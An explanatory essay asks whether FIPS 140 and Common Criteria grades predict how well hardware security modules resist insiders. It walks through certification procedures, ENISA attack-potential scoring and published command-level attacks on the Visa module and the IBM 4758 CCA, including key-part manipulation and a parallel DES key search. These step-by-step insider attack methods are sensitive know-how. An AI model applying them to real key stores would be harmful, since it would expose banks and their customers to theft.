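# Whether security certification predicts how well protected keys resist insiders

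## Protected keys, certificates and insiders: the claim to be tested

A cryptographic key is a secret number that lets its holder decrypt data, sign documents or prove an identity. Anyone who copies the key can do the same, and the owner may not notice for years because the original is still in place. Banks, certificate authorities (companies that vouch for the identity of websites) and cloud providers therefore keep their most valuable keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a dedicated device that uses keys on request and should never release them unencrypted. Manufacturers submit these devices for evaluation under two schemes, FIPS 140 in the United States and Canada and the Common Criteria internationally, and a device that passes gets a certificate with a grade.

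Buyers often take a high grade as evidence that a dishonest employee, or a thief with the device on a workbench, would fail to extract the keys. The grade might show only that the product passed a documented set of tests. The difference matters to a bank choosing an HSM and to people writing security standards for AI companies, who have to decide whether to ask for certified hardware to protect model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

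### Why a bank keeps its master key in an HSM

When multi-user operating systems arrived in the 1960s, bugs and design limits left keys and PINs exposed to other programs on the same machine, according to *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, a University of Cambridge web page that accompanied a software attack on a later device. Manufacturers responded with HSMs, separate boxes such as the IBM 3848 and the Visa Security Module. These early boxes were little more than a microprocessor in a strong metal case, with a switch that wiped the keys by cutting the power when someone opened the lid.

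Cash machines brought the technology into ordinary business. *Cryptographic processors* (Anderson, Bond and colleagues, 2005) describes how banks computed PINs. The HSM encrypts the customer's account number under a secret PIN derivation key, keeps the first four of the resulting sixteen hexadecimal digits, and converts them to decimal digits. Account numbers are not very secret, so anyone who holds the PIN derivation key can work out the PIN that the bank issued to any customer.

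A bank has many such keys, including a separate one for each cash machine. The early Visa module had very little memory, so its designers kept a few master keys inside the device and stored the rest outside it in encrypted form. If Km is a master key, E(Km, K) is another key K encrypted under it. The bank's ordinary computer, the host, stores E(Km, K) in a database. To use K, the host sends E(Km, K) and the data to the HSM, which decrypts K internally, does the computation and returns only the result.

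The arrangement is efficient, but it concentrates the risk in Km. Staff can see the database of encrypted keys without learning anything useful, but someone who has both the database and Km can decrypt every other key the bank owns, including the PIN derivation key. Km therefore has the strongest case of any secret in the bank for being kept in an expensive certified box.

An HSM also enforces rules about how its keys may be used. In a cash-machine network, it may check a PIN that a customer has typed but refuse to generate a PIN for a new account. A web company may want only the simplest rule, that a private key never leaves the device. Anderson and colleagues note that certificate authorities can have the HSM enforce dual control (no one person can complete a sensitive operation alone) and keep a signed record of who did what. These rules matter because an attacker who cannot extract a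 key may still be able to use it. Someone who takes over a server that can call any HSM function can use the key for as long as the access lasts. Extraction is worse, because a thief with a copy of the key can use it without further access.

### FIPS 140 and its four levels

FIPS 140 is a US federal standard for cryptographic modules. A module is the hardware, firmware or software, inside a stated boundary, that holds keys and computes with them, such as an HSM or a software library. Certification is called "validation" under FIPS 140, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the validation programme jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. Independent accredited laboratories test each module, and the programme reviews each laboratory's submission before validating the module.

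NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page lists giving US federal agencies a "security metric" for buying equipment as one goal of the programme. Agencies that must encrypt data have little choice but to use validated modules, because NIST treats data protected by unvalidated cryptography as plaintext. The programme has validated more than 5,000 modules since it began.

NIST describes the grades as four increasing, qualitative levels. The requirements behind them cover eleven areas, including interfaces, authentication, physical security, self-tests and the handling of keys. "Qualitative" deserves some attention, because nothing in the scheme fixes how much harder Level 4 is to break than Level 3. Trend Micro's *About FIPS* condenses the levels of the second edition, FIPS 140-2, roughly as follows:

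| Level | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with no obvious security holes |
| 2 | Physical evidence of tampering; authentication by role |
| 3 | Physical resistance to tampering; authentication of the individual user |
| 4 | Further physical security requirements |

The standard's wording, as reproduced by DataLocker, requires a Level 4 module to have a complete envelope of protection that detects and responds to all unauthorised attempts at physical access. On paper, this gives the bank much more protection than a Level 2 module, which should let staff see afterwards that someone has opened the case. Tamper-response circuitry in a Level 4 module should erase the master key before the intruder reaches it. The IBM 4758, the first device to reach Level 4 under the original edition of the standard, had a urethane sheet with four overlapping zigzag conductors wrapped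 around its electronics, as well as sensors for radiation and cold. It needed the cold sensor because a memory chip below about −20°C holds its contents for many minutes without power.

A certificate includes more than a security level. For the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library, NIST lists an overall Level 1, an expiry date in November 2031, and "N/A" for both physical security and non-invasive security (protection against the leakage of keys through power use and the like). Under a caveat, the validation covers only the module's approved mode of operation and gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside. These details are public, but a buyer who reads only "FIPS 140-3 validated" would miss them.

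The scheme is finishing a slow move from FIPS 140-2, which dates from 2001, to FIPS 140-3, which the Secretary of Commerce approved in March 2019. The new edition takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790:2012 and its tests from ISO/IEC 24759:2017, though NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* page mentions few major changes to the technical requirements. A new certificate normally stays on the Active list for five years. FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to the Historical list on 21 September 2026 (Ivezic, 2026, *FIPS 140-2 Sunset*). Agencies may keep the modules they cover in existing systems but may not put them in new ones. The certificates moved because the edition changed, and NIST made no finding that the modules had become easier to break.

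There are still fairly few replacement certificates. In *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, Hurst (2026) counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December 2026, including software. HSMs have been among the later products to be validated. The Thales Luna T-Series reached Level 3 under FIPS 140-3 only in 2026, and it was the first US-made HSM to do so, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation*. A bank that bought its HSM a few years ago may well have one whose certificate is now historical.

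### The Common Criteria and the seven assurance levels

The Common Criteria date from around 2000 and apply to all types of security products, including smartcards and operating systems. Accredited laboratories evaluate the products, and national schemes issue the certificates under an international recognition arrangement. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) gathered records of 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates from the official portal. They report that an evaluation takes months or even years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more.

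FIPS 140 applies one fixed list of requirements to every module at a given level. Under the Common Criteria, the vendor instead writes a security target, a document that identifies the product and sets out the security claims the laboratory will check. Vendors usually start from a protection profile, a template for a class of product such as smartcards. A product that "meets the criteria" therefore meets the criteria its vendor claimed, within a defined scope, as Mariia Bakhtina, a research specialist at Masaryk University, explained in Help Net Security's *Security certification is a snapshot, and buyers read too much into it* (2026). The certificate applies to a fixed configuration and usually expires after five years.

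A Common Criteria certificate carries an evaluation assurance level, from EAL1 to EAL7, which grades the depth of the evaluation. Two products can make identical security claims and carry different EALs because one laboratory examined its product more thoroughly. FIPS levels and EALs therefore aren't equivalent. Moving from FIPS Level 2 to Level 3 mostly adds requirements for protective features in the device, whereas moving from EAL2 to EAL4 mostly adds checks by the evaluator. According to Janovsky and colleagues, the Common Criteria assume that a product will most likely be secure if the process that produced it was correct. But the scheme also includes a requirement, AVA_VAN, graded 1 to 5, that the evaluator search for vulnerabilities and try to exploit them.

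### Four kinds of insider

An insider is someone whose legitimate role gives them access that an outsider would first have to gain. Designers of cryptographic hardware have long worried about insiders. The Walker family sold US Navy keys and cipher machine designs to the Soviet Union for over twenty years. Anderson and colleagues report that the damage convinced the National Security Agency that cipher machines should, as far as possible, resist dishonest insiders as well as capture by an enemy. Bank HSMs must similarly stop a malicious employee from discovering the PIN of every account.

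But "insider" lumps together people with very different powers, and a device that defeats one of them may do nothing about another.

A role holder has an account on the HSM itself. Key custodians each keep part of a key and enter it when the device needs it. Security officers configure the device and decide who else may use it. Neither has to break in, because the power to do harm comes with the login, and the standard defence is to divide that power. With the Visa module, two service engineers each carried one component of a key to a new cash machine, which combined them by exclusive-or, a bit-by-bit operation written ⊕:

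K = K1 ⊕ K2

If the components are random, an engineer who knows K1 learns nothing about K, because every possible value of K corresponds to exactly one value of K2. A bank can split its master key between two custodians in the same way.

The host administrator runs the computer that sends commands to the HSM. This person may hold no special role on the HSM and may never have seen it, but can copy the database of encrypted keys and send any command that the bank's own software can send, in any order and as often as the HSM will accept them. Anderson and colleagues write that the designer of such a device's command set would usually assume that the opponent controls the host. The strength of the metal case is irrelevant against this insider. The bank needs to know whether some sequence of permitted commands reveals the master key or a key encrypted under it.

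The only obstacle for a technician with physical access is the module's case. Early bank HSMs needed a visit every year or two to replace the battery that preserved the keys while the power was off, and a technician could disable the tamper circuit on one visit and collect the keys on the next. Later designs such as the 4758 put the batteries outside the protected envelope. Filling the case with epoxy resin gave only limited protection. The Cambridge page describes an attacker who has a few minutes alone with the device, scrapes the resin away with a knife and clips a probe to the processor's wiring; anyone who could pass for a maintenance engineer had a reasonable chance of success. Data-centre staff, couriers and whoever handles the module when the bank throws it out also have time alone with the hardware. A bank can also limit that time with guards and cameras.

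Employees of the manufacturer can attack a device before the bank receives it, because they design the sensors, write the firmware and may load the first keys. Knowledge of the design can be enough on its own. Early modules had lid switches and sometimes photodiodes and seismometers, but an attacker who knew the layout could drill past them. Keys are also exposed while they are being loaded into new devices. Anderson and colleagues mention a pay-TV operator that programmed its smartcards with software on ordinary PCs. The operator sold one of the PCs second-hand, and the software became public after a curious buyer recovered the deleted files. That leak was accidental, but an employee with access to the PCs could have copied the software at any time.

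Insiders can also collude. Dual control stops one dishonest custodian but not two who cooperate. Insiders with different kinds of access can combine what they have. A technician who extracts the master key still needs the encrypted keys, and the administrator who can copy those lacks the master key. Together they can compute every PIN in the bank. A claim that a device "resists insiders" is therefore incomplete until it specifies which insiders, and how many of them are working together.

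### What "predicts" could mean

The statement that certification predicts resistance has at least three readings.

The weakest version of the claim is that certified products are harder to break, on average, than uncertified ones. This is difficult to check for HSMs in particular. US agencies are not allowed to rely on unvalidated cryptography, so a manufacturer with federal customers can hardly go without a certificate. The uncertified devices probably differ in other ways too, such as being cheaper or built for other customers.

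Another reading of the claim is that products certified at higher levels resist insiders better, so that a Level 3 module outperforms a Level 2 module, or an EAL5 product outperforms an EAL2 one. Public lists record the level of every product, so researchers can at least look for a pattern, but they have to compare similar products. A Level 1 software library has no physical protection to test, so comparing it with a Level 3 HSM would mostly show the difference between software and hardware.

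The strongest reading is the absolute one, that a product certified at a given level will defeat a stated attacker. For example, a Level 3 module would keep the bank's master key from a skilled technician who has the module to himself for a weekend. The claim means nothing unless it specifies the attacker's time, skill, knowledge, access and equipment, which evaluators combine into a score called attack potential.

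These claims are far apart, as two hypothetical cases show. Suppose the technician with a free weekend extracts the key from 90 per cent of uncertified modules, 80 per cent of Level 2 modules and 70 per cent of Level 3 modules. Certified products do better than uncertified ones, and higher levels do better than lower ones, but the bank with a Level 3 module should still expect to lose its master key. Now suppose he fails against every module on the market. The absolute claim is then true at every level, but the grades don't help the bank choose a module.

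Which reading a buyer needs depends on the decision. A bank choosing between two similarly priced HSMs can make do with a ranking, but one that wants to drop the second custodian, or to house the device in a building it doesn't control, is relying on the absolute claim. FIPS 140 does not make that claim. According to Wikipedia's *FIPS 140*, the standard does not purport to give sufficient conditions for a conforming module to be secure, still less a system built on one. The grades may still be good evidence of security, just as an exam result can be good evidence of ability without guaranteeing it.

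### The five premises

The argument that insiders could not extract an HSM's master key because the HSM has a high-level certificate relies on five premises, which are usually unstated.

1. **The tests address insiders.** The laboratory considered people with a login, with control of the host, with the device in their hands or with a job at the manufacturer. This could easily be true of one kind of insider and false of another, so the premise needs a separate answer for each, and one more for collusion.

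2. **The tests measure resistance.** A product can pass because it is hard to break or because it has the features and paperwork on a list. The two may go together, but a check that a tamper sensor is present is a different exercise from a week spent trying to get past it.

3. **The evaluators are free to fail a product.** A pass is informative only if a weak product would have failed. That depends on who chooses and pays the laboratory, and on what follows for everyone involved when a certified product turns out to have a serious flaw.

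4. **The product in use is the one evaluated.** The certificate applies to particular versions and settings inside a boundary. The bank's module may have newer firmware, extra commands that the bank asked for, or a configuration that the laboratory never saw.

5. **Outcomes bear the grades out.** If the grades track resistance, certified and higher-graded products should show fewer flaws, or milder ones, once researchers and criminals have had some years to work on them.

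The absolute claim holds only if all of the first four premises are true. For example, if the laboratory never considered the host administrator, the bank has learned nothing about how well the product resists that person, even if the laboratory tested hard and honestly and the bank keeps carefully to the certified version. The premise about outcomes is instead a check on the result as a whole. A strong statistical pattern could justify ranking products by level even if nobody could explain how the tests had produced it.

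However, outcomes are weaker evidence about insiders than about outsiders. Researchers publish the flaws they find, but a custodian who copies a master key does not report it, and a bank that discovers the copy has strong reasons not to disclose it. A device with no reported insider breaches may therefore be one that no insider has beaten, or one whose breaches nobody outside the bank has heard about. The case for certificates cannot rest on the record alone, so each of its other premises must be tested separately against the schemes' published procedures, researchers' attacks on certified devices, and the cases that became public.

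## How a level is earned: checklists and attempted attacks

A product can pass an evaluation because skilled people tried to break it and failed, or because it has every feature on a list. FIPS 140-3 relies almost entirely on a list. The Common Criteria allow more variation. Some of their certificates also depend mostly on a list, but laboratories that evaluate smartcard chips spend months attacking the chips and score the effort each successful attack took.

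### A module's route through FIPS 140-3

The vendor hires an accredited laboratory and writes extensive documentation. ISO/IEC 24759, the international standard that supplies the tests, breaks the requirements into numbered assertions and lists the evidence the vendor must supply and the tests the laboratory must carry out for each one. NIST can change both lists, and *FIPS 140-3 Derived Test Requirements (DTR)* (Schaffer, 2020) sets out NIST's changes for the new edition.

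Assertion 02.24, for example, concerns the signal a module gives when one of its services uses an approved algorithm. The vendor describes the signal, and the tester checks the description, runs the services and looks for the signal. Most of the standard works like this, stating a property that a tester can check with a yes or no answer. Lawlor (2025), in slides from the testing company Lightship Security, calls the process "highly prescriptive".

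Algorithms are tested separately. The module computes outputs from inputs NIST supplies, and these are compared with known correct answers to check that it implements an algorithm such as AES correctly. The vendor must also justify the module's source of randomness, because an attacker may be able to guess keys generated from a weak source. NIST tightened this requirement in April 2026, and from 2027 vendors will have to have physical noise sources evaluated under several operating conditions, according to *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2026), NIST's log of changes to the programme's guidance.

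The laboratory then sends its results to the validation programme. According to NIST, government reviewers read the package and raise comments with the laboratory, and the programme issues the validation once the two sides agree. The reviewers work from the laboratory's report throughout. sec-certs' *Intel FNIC Control Plane Cryptographic Module* tracks one module through NIST's public lists. The module was already waiting in June 2025 and waited 250 days before review began. Reviewers had it for 50 days, the laboratory took another 40 to deal with their comments, and the module reached finalisation on 14 May 2026, after at least 341 days on the list. Lawlor warns vendors that validation can take significantly longer than they expect.

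### What Levels 2, 3 and 4 add

The requirements in ISO/IEC 19790, the standard behind FIPS 140-3, rise as follows in the three areas that matter most to someone worried about insiders:

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical protection | Opaque case or coating that shows signs of tampering | Strong case or hard coating; key erasure when someone opens a cover or door | Envelope around the module that detects intrusion and erases keys; protection against induced faults |
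| Operator authentication | By role or by individual | By individual | By individual, with more than one factor |
| Abnormal temperature and voltage | No requirement | Sensors that react, or tests showing that extremes do not expose keys | Sensors that react |

The last row covers chilling memory chips and disturbing the power supply, which can make a processor skip instructions. The standard calls the sensors environmental failure protection and the alternative environmental failure testing. The older FIPS 140-2 required one or the other only at Level 4, so a bank cannot assume that an older Level 3 module has the sensors or underwent the testing.

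IBM built its 4765 coprocessor, a descendant of the 4758, to reach Level 4 under the older edition. In the device's public security policy, IBM (2012) describes a protective mesh and tamper circuitry that stay active from when the module leaves the factory. When the circuitry senses an attack, it erases the most critical memory within microseconds. It also responds to extreme temperatures and voltages, including an attempt to cool only part of the module. The memory that holds the core secrets regularly inverts its stored bits, because a value left unchanged for years can leave a physical trace in the transistors. Removing the card from its slot sets a warning flag but erases nothing unless the bank's own software reacts to the flag.

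These features would hinder the technician with a free weekend. A laboratory can also test each one, for instance by heating the module past its temperature limit and confirming that it has erased the keys.

Some items on the list are aimed at people with a login. Level 3 requires individual authentication, which lets a bank tie an action to a named employee if somebody keeps and reads the records. Levels 3 and 4 also prohibit loading secret keys by hand in plain form. Staff must enter them encrypted, over a trusted channel, or as separate components, which a bank can divide between custodians. FIPS therefore addresses some insiders by requiring features that make dual control possible, but the test doesn't cover whether the bank uses them.

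### Whether anyone has to try to break in

Testers do use some force at the upper levels. The Level 4 envelope has to detect cutting, drilling, milling, grinding and dissolving. But the standard names these methods in advance, and the tester only has to confirm that the module reacts to them. ISO/IEC 24759 has no test in which a skilled team gets several weeks to extract the keys by any means it can think of.

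NIST's guidance has not added a penetration-testing requirement either. The entries in its log from July 2023 to November 2026 deal mostly with algorithms, self-tests, randomness and documentation. Two new items concern physical security, one on environmental testing and one on reusing evidence from earlier physical tests. For the older edition, ICMC's *FIPS 140 Validation Process*, a set of conference slides for vendors, listed penetration testing among the things a vendor has to arrange separately.

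The treatment of side channels, which leak keys through timing, power use or radiation, is harder to defend. ISO/IEC 19790 has a section on such leaks and an annex for approved test metrics. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 17825, specifies the metrics for Levels 3 and 4, according to ISO/IEC (2024). The US and Canadian programme, however, replaced the annex with its own document, *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2020). A draft revision followed under the same title (NIST, 2021), but NIST still lists the document without a revision number, while three of its sister documents have reached a first or second revision. The guidance log has no entry on the subject.

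As far as these documents show, NIST has approved no pass mark for side-channel resistance at any level, which fits the "N/A" for non-invasive security on the Go module's certificate. Vendors may build in countermeasures and describe them, and many do. But a Level 3 HSM that leaked its master key through its power consumption could still meet every requirement the laboratory tested.

### A Common Criteria evaluation at AVA_VAN.5

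In a Common Criteria evaluation, the laboratory examines only the claims in the vendor's security target, as Patel (2026) explains in *SoK* from experience as an evaluator at an accredited US laboratory. The evaluator follows the vendor's manuals to set up the product in the exact configuration the target covers, runs the tests, looks for vulnerabilities and records evidence for each verdict.

Common Criteria evaluations differ greatly in how hard the evaluator tries to break the product. The US scheme has dropped evaluation assurance levels and instead requires every product in a category to match one protection profile exactly. Evaluators carry out the tests prescribed for it. Much of the work Patel describes resembles FIPS testing. Evaluators offer a device one algorithm at a time, watch the network traffic and compare it with the claims made for the device. A firewall tested this way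 and a smartcard chip attacked for months can both be "Common Criteria certified".

The difference is the grade of AVA_VAN, the vulnerability-search requirement. *Cybersecurity requirements for platforms of smartcards and similar devices including secure elements* (2026), a draft European standard, equates AVA_VAN.4 with resistance to attackers with moderate attack potential and AVA_VAN.5 with resistance to those with high potential. Only EAL6 and EAL7 include AVA_VAN.5 automatically. A vendor can add it to a lower level, but the certificate then reads "EAL5+" or similar, and the buyer has to look up what the plus sign stands for.

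At AVA_VAN.5 the evaluator studies the design documents, source code and published research, lists the places where the product might fail and devises attacks on them. For smartcards and similar devices, the European rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), published by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The rules include a catalogue of attacks that the laboratory must at least consider. These include cutting or adding wires inside the chip, disabling its sensors, inducing errors with a laser or a voltage spike, measuring its power use, misusing its test functions, interfering with its random numbers and sending it commands its designers did not expect. The laboratory chooses which attacks to carry out, with the agreement of the certification body (the organisation that issues the certificate). ENISA also encourages laboratories to look for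 new attacks.

ENISA suggests about three person-months of testing for a new chip, and one to three for a product built on a chip that already has a certificate. A determined thief could take longer, but evaluators make up some of the difference by starting with advantages a thief would lack. They may receive open samples, which are versions of the product that run the evaluator's own test programs or leave out some of the countermeasures. Evaluators can scan an open sample for weak spots without destroying the chip, then apply what they learn to the real product.

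### How the points work

An evaluator who finds a working attack adds up what it required. ENISA's method divides every attack into two phases. Identification is the work of inventing the attack and showing that it succeeds. Exploitation is the work of repeating it on another copy of the product, on the assumption that a different person does this from a written script. Each phase earns points for each factor, and the two totals are added together:

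| Factor | Range | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | under an hour to over four months | 0–6 | 0–10 |
| Expertise | layman to experts in several fields | 0–7 | 0–6 |
| Knowledge of the product | public to known by only a few individuals | 0–9 | 0–5 |
| Access to samples | under 10 to over 100 | 0–3 | 0–6 |
| Equipment | none to several kinds of bespoke equipment | 0–7 | 0–8 |
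| Open samples | public to never leaving the developer | 0–9 | not allowed |

A month of work in exploitation counts for more than a month in identification because exploitation must be repeated for every victim. Equipment is classified mostly by price. It is standard up to €10,000, specialised from there to €200,000, and bespoke above that. An attack rated "not practical" on at least one factor goes in the top band, whatever its other points.

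The successful attack with the lowest point total determines the product's rating. Below 16 points, the product has no rating. From 16 to 20 it resists attackers with basic attack potential, from 21 to 24 enhanced-basic, from 25 to 30 moderate, and from 31 upwards high. A chip therefore fails AVA_VAN.5 if the laboratory finds any successful attack worth 30 points or fewer. It can pass even if the laboratory extracted a key, as long as the extraction scored at least 31. The points have no unit, and the table doesn't show how to convert them into a sum of money or a probability of theft.

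The payment card industry's HSM standard, PCI PTS HSM, also scores how difficult attacks are. For its main physical requirements, it sets a minimum number of points for a whole attack and a separate minimum for the exploitation phase. A bank whose HSM has both a FIPS certificate and a PCI approval therefore has two rather different kinds of evidence about the same device.

The points used below come from the February 2025 text of version 2 of ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*. ENISA's web page for the document now lists a final version 2 dated 16 December 2025. The tables apply to chips. The European scheme puts complete HSMs in another category, "hardware devices with security boxes", which has its own scoring rules.

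### One attack, scored for an outsider and an insider

Suppose an HSM keeps its master key in a smartcard-type secure chip. An attacker removes the chip's packaging and fires a laser at one spot during encryption, corrupting the calculation. If the laser hits the right place at the right moment, the attacker can work out the key by comparing faulty outputs with correct ones. This example is invented, but the points it illustrates come from ENISA.

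The outsider is an expert with no connection to the manufacturer. To aim the laser, he needs confidential details of the chip's layout, which the manufacturer restricts to a few teams (ENISA calls such information "critical"). He also needs open samples, which the manufacturer protects at the next grade down ("sensitive"). With both, he takes just under a month to develop the attack and uses up about twenty ordinary chips. A reasonably proficient person could then repeat it from the script in a few days.

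| Factor | Identification | Exploitation | Points an insider need not earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time: under a month, then under a week | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Expertise: expert, then proficient | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Knowledge: critical, then none beyond the script | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Samples: under 30, then under 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Equipment: specialised in both phases | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Open samples: sensitive | 5 | – | 5 |
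| **Total** | **23** | **10** | **12** |

The outsider's attack scores 23 + 10 = 33. When a laboratory has used open samples, ENISA also requires an estimate for an attacker without them, and the lower of the two figures normally counts. Without open samples, the outsider needs more than a month (5 points instead of 3) and more than a hundred chips (3 instead of 1), but saves the 5 points for the open samples:

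5 + 5 + 6 + 3 + 3 + 10 = 32

The chip's rating for this attack is therefore 32, one point above the minimum for the high band, so the chip passes AVA_VAN.5.

Now let an engineer at the manufacturer carry out the same attack. He has the layout on his screen, and the open samples and ordinary chips in a drawer. He still needs the month, the expertise and the laser, but he does not have to earn the other 12 points:

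33 − 12 = 21

A score of 21 is in the enhanced-basic band, two grades below high. An insider with the layout but no open samples scores 26, and one with open samples but no layout scores 28. Both scores are in the moderate band, one grade below high. If the engineer can also use his employer's laser bench in the evenings, his score falls from 21 to 14, which is too low for any rating.

The chip and the physics of the attack are the same in every case, but about a third of the outsider's points came from the manufacturer keeping documents and samples away from him. ENISA's method accounts for dishonest employees, but only as people who help another attacker. The points for confidential information reflect how hard it would be to get, including by theft or collusion, and for the more secret grades of information the evaluation includes an audit of the manufacturer's sites. This scoring is sensible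 for an outsider who has to bribe an employee, but it credits the product with an obstacle that the employee would not face.

The rating holds for a bank technician, though not for the manufacturer's engineer. The table gives no points for obtaining up to nine samples, and it assumes that the attacker can work on them for as long as he likes. This suits bank cards, since any customer can take one home. The outsider's score of 32 therefore applies to an attacker who already has the chip, so the technician's access to the machine room doesn't lower it. He also knows no more about the chip's layout than a stranger does, and the score would drop only if he found a partner at the manufacturer.

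The scoring also depends on how long a stolen key remains useful. In ENISA's example, if a smartcard holds only its own key, the bank cancels that key within days of a reported loss, so an attack that takes a week is useless. If the card holds a key shared by the whole system, an attack can be useful even after a year. A bank's master key is much closer to the shared key, and an insider who copies it will not alert the bank to cancel it.

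A buyer can't easily repeat these sums for a real product, because the scores go into the laboratory's technical report. Patel notes that schemes publish the security target and a certification report but keep the technical report confidential. The buyer sees "AVA_VAN.5" but not whether the easiest attack scored 31 or 50, or how many of the points came from the manufacturer's secrecy.

### What the checklist does better

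The laser example also shows a weakness of scoring. The outsider's rating was one point above the line. If the certification body had decided that a proficient attacker could have developed the attack, the identification score would have dropped by 3 points, bringing the rating down to 29, and the chip would have failed. ENISA distinguishes experts from proficient attackers mainly by whether an attacker can invent and adapt attacks or only follow instructions, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree about that. The developer can challenge the calculation before certification, and the certification body decides if the parties can't agree.

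Two good teams may also find different attacks in three months. The smartcard industry has long worked on this problem. Slides from the smartcard research conference CARDIS (2012) present attack catalogues and laboratory qualification as ways to make evaluations more consistent, and describe choosing which attacks to try as some of the most important work. Still, a laboratory's result depends on which evaluators did the testing.

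Scripted tests depend much less on the tester than attempted attacks do. Two laboratories that check whether a module erases its keys above a given temperature should get the same answer, and a buyer comparing two Level 3 modules knows that both had to meet the same requirements. Checklists can also be used on the thousands of products that nobody will pay experts to attack for three months.

The checklists also catch real mistakes. Patel describes a typical case in which a security target lists twelve cipher suites (combinations of algorithms for an encrypted connection) and the evaluator finds that the device offers nine. In another, a device accepts a chain of digital certificates that the evaluator has deliberately broken. The second error could let an attacker pose as a trusted server, and a methodical tester can find it without being brilliant. Nobody should keep a master key in a module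 with a faulty cipher or predictable random numbers, however strong its casing. A vendor who knows that the laboratory will check for such errors has a good reason to fix them beforehand.

A checklist covers only what its writers thought of, and an attacker can try something else. An insider also knows which defences are in place. In *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!*, a 2019 talk on a FIPS 140-2 Level 3 HSM, Bedrune and Campana began their security assessment with an attacker who can run commands on the host. They named insiders and a malicious data-centre employee among those who might have that access. A FIPS level comes with no such description of an attacker. A tester can confirm that every documented command works as described without checking whether a combination of them would reveal a key.

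For the bank, a FIPS 140-3 certificate is therefore good evidence that its HSM has certain defences and that they work under the listed tests. At Level 4 it also measures resistance to drilling and similar attacks, but otherwise it hardly measures resistance at all. AVA_VAN.5 measures resistance to a skilled attacker who has the product and a few months to work on it, but no help from its manufacturer. That covers much of what a technician could do to a chip. For an attack by the manufacturer's own engineer, the certified grade is too high by the number of points that the manufacturer's secrecy added to the score.

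## Insiders who may send the module commands

A host administrator can attack the bank's keys by sending commands to the HSM. The HSM answers the host's commands and cannot distinguish those sent by the bank's own software from those sent by an administrator's script. In a command-level attack, every command is valid, but the designers did not foresee the order or the inputs. The tamper sensors do not react because nobody touches the case.

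The Visa module of the 1980s had a very simple flaw of this kind. The bank's HSM needed a copy of the key that two service engineers carried in parts to each new cash machine. The host held both components encrypted under the master key Km, and one of the HSM's commands combined them:

E(Km, K1), E(Km, K2) → E(Km, K1 ⊕ K2)

Ross Anderson noticed that a programmer could supply K1 twice. Any number combined with itself by exclusive-or is zero, so the HSM would return a working cash-machine key that the programmer knew was all zeros. Another command encrypted the PIN derivation key under a cash machine's key so that it could be sent out. A programmer who specified the all-zero key in that command could decrypt the result on his own computer and work out every customer's PIN. According to Anderson and colleagues, the flaw had gone unnoticed for over a decade.

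Each command was reasonable by itself, and the module's original designer assured Anderson's group that the device had been secure when he sold it to Visa. He blamed the commands that others added later. One bank, for example, commissioned an extra command to renumber its accounts without issuing new PINs. The designers warned the bank to remove the command after the conversion, but the bank forgot. A year or so later, a programmer realised that he could use the command to find the difference between any customer's original PIN and his own.

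### How one custodian could alter a key

Most banks that bought an IBM 4758 ran IBM's Common Cryptographic Architecture (CCA) on it, a free package for financial work with about 150 commands, far more than the Visa module had. Mike Bond, a Cambridge researcher, found several weaknesses in the package, and in 2001 he and his colleague Richard Clayton turned them into a working attack.

One weakness lay in how banks load a shared key. Two banks that exchange keys need a common key to encrypt them with, and no higher key exists to protect that one on its journey. The sending bank therefore splits it into three parts and gives each to a different courier. At the other end, three security officers enter the parts, and the module combines them:

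K = K1 ⊕ K2 ⊕ K3

Splitting the key this way prevents any single dishonest officer from learning K, but it doesn't protect K's integrity. An officer who enters K3 ⊕ d in place of her component, K3, changes the result to K ⊕ d. She doesn't know either key, but she knows exactly how they differ, because she chose d.

Control over d is dangerous because of how the CCA labels keys. Every key has a type, which limits the commands that accept it. A data key may encrypt anything the host sends, but a PIN derivation key may not, because encrypting an account number under it gives the customer's PIN. The CCA represents each type as a number and combines that number by exclusive-or with the key that encrypts the typed key. A PIN derivation key P therefore arrives from another bank as E(K ⊕ Tpin, P), where Tpin is the number for its type.

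Suppose the dishonest officer has chosen d = Tpin ⊕ Tdata, so that the module holds K ⊕ Tpin ⊕ Tdata as the shared key. If someone now imports P and declares it to be a data key, the module adds Tdata before decrypting:

(K ⊕ Tpin ⊕ Tdata) ⊕ Tdata = K ⊕ Tpin

This is the right key for the parcel, so the decryption succeeds and P enters the bank's database labelled as a data key. Bond and Anderson (2001), in *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems*, point out that banks could use the same trick legitimately to import keys from older systems.

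Adding custodians did not help much. The CCA had one permission for entering the first part of a key and a single shared permission for entering all the others. Even at a bank with five custodians, two of them, one with each permission, could together load a key of their own choosing, though neither could do so alone. Each extra custodian was also one more person who could alter the key.

### Dividing the search among many keys

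Bond and Clayton's attack also depended on guessing. The CCA used DES, a 1970s cipher with 56-bit keys, and a stronger form called triple DES, for which it used two DES keys as the halves of one longer key. There are 2^56 DES keys, about 72 million billion. Clayton and Bond's *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys* describes a $995 circuit board that tested 33.33 million keys a second. At that speed, trying every key would take about 69 years.

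An attacker who would be content with any one of many keys can do much better. The CCA let its users create as many keys as they liked. The attacker has the module encrypt the same test value under 16,384 different unknown keys (2^14 of them) and takes the results away. The board then encrypts the test value under one candidate key after another and compares each output with all 16,384 results at once. Every trial has 16,384 chances of success, so the average number of trials per key found is

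2^56 / 2^14 = 2^42

The board runs 2^42 trials in about 37 hours. A search has a 50% chance of finding its first match within 25.4 hours, and only one in a thousand should take longer than ten and a half days.

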